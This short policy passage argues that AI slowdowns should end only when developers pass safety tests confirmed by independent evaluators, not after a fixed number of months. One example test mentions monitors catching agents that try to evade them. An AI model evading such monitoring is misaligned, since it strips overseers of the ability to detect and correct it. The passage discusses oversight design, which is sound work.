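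A slowdown that lasts for a fixed number of months gives developers little reason to finish the safety work, because it ends whether or not they do. Amodei defines pacing as taking adequate time to make models safe and having outside evaluators confirm it. An agreement could name the tests a developer must pass before it continues, such as showing that its monitors catch agents that try to evade them. A company that neglected safety would then wait longer than one that didn't. The evaluators would need enough independence to withhold approval even when a company had billions of dollars of chips sitting idle.
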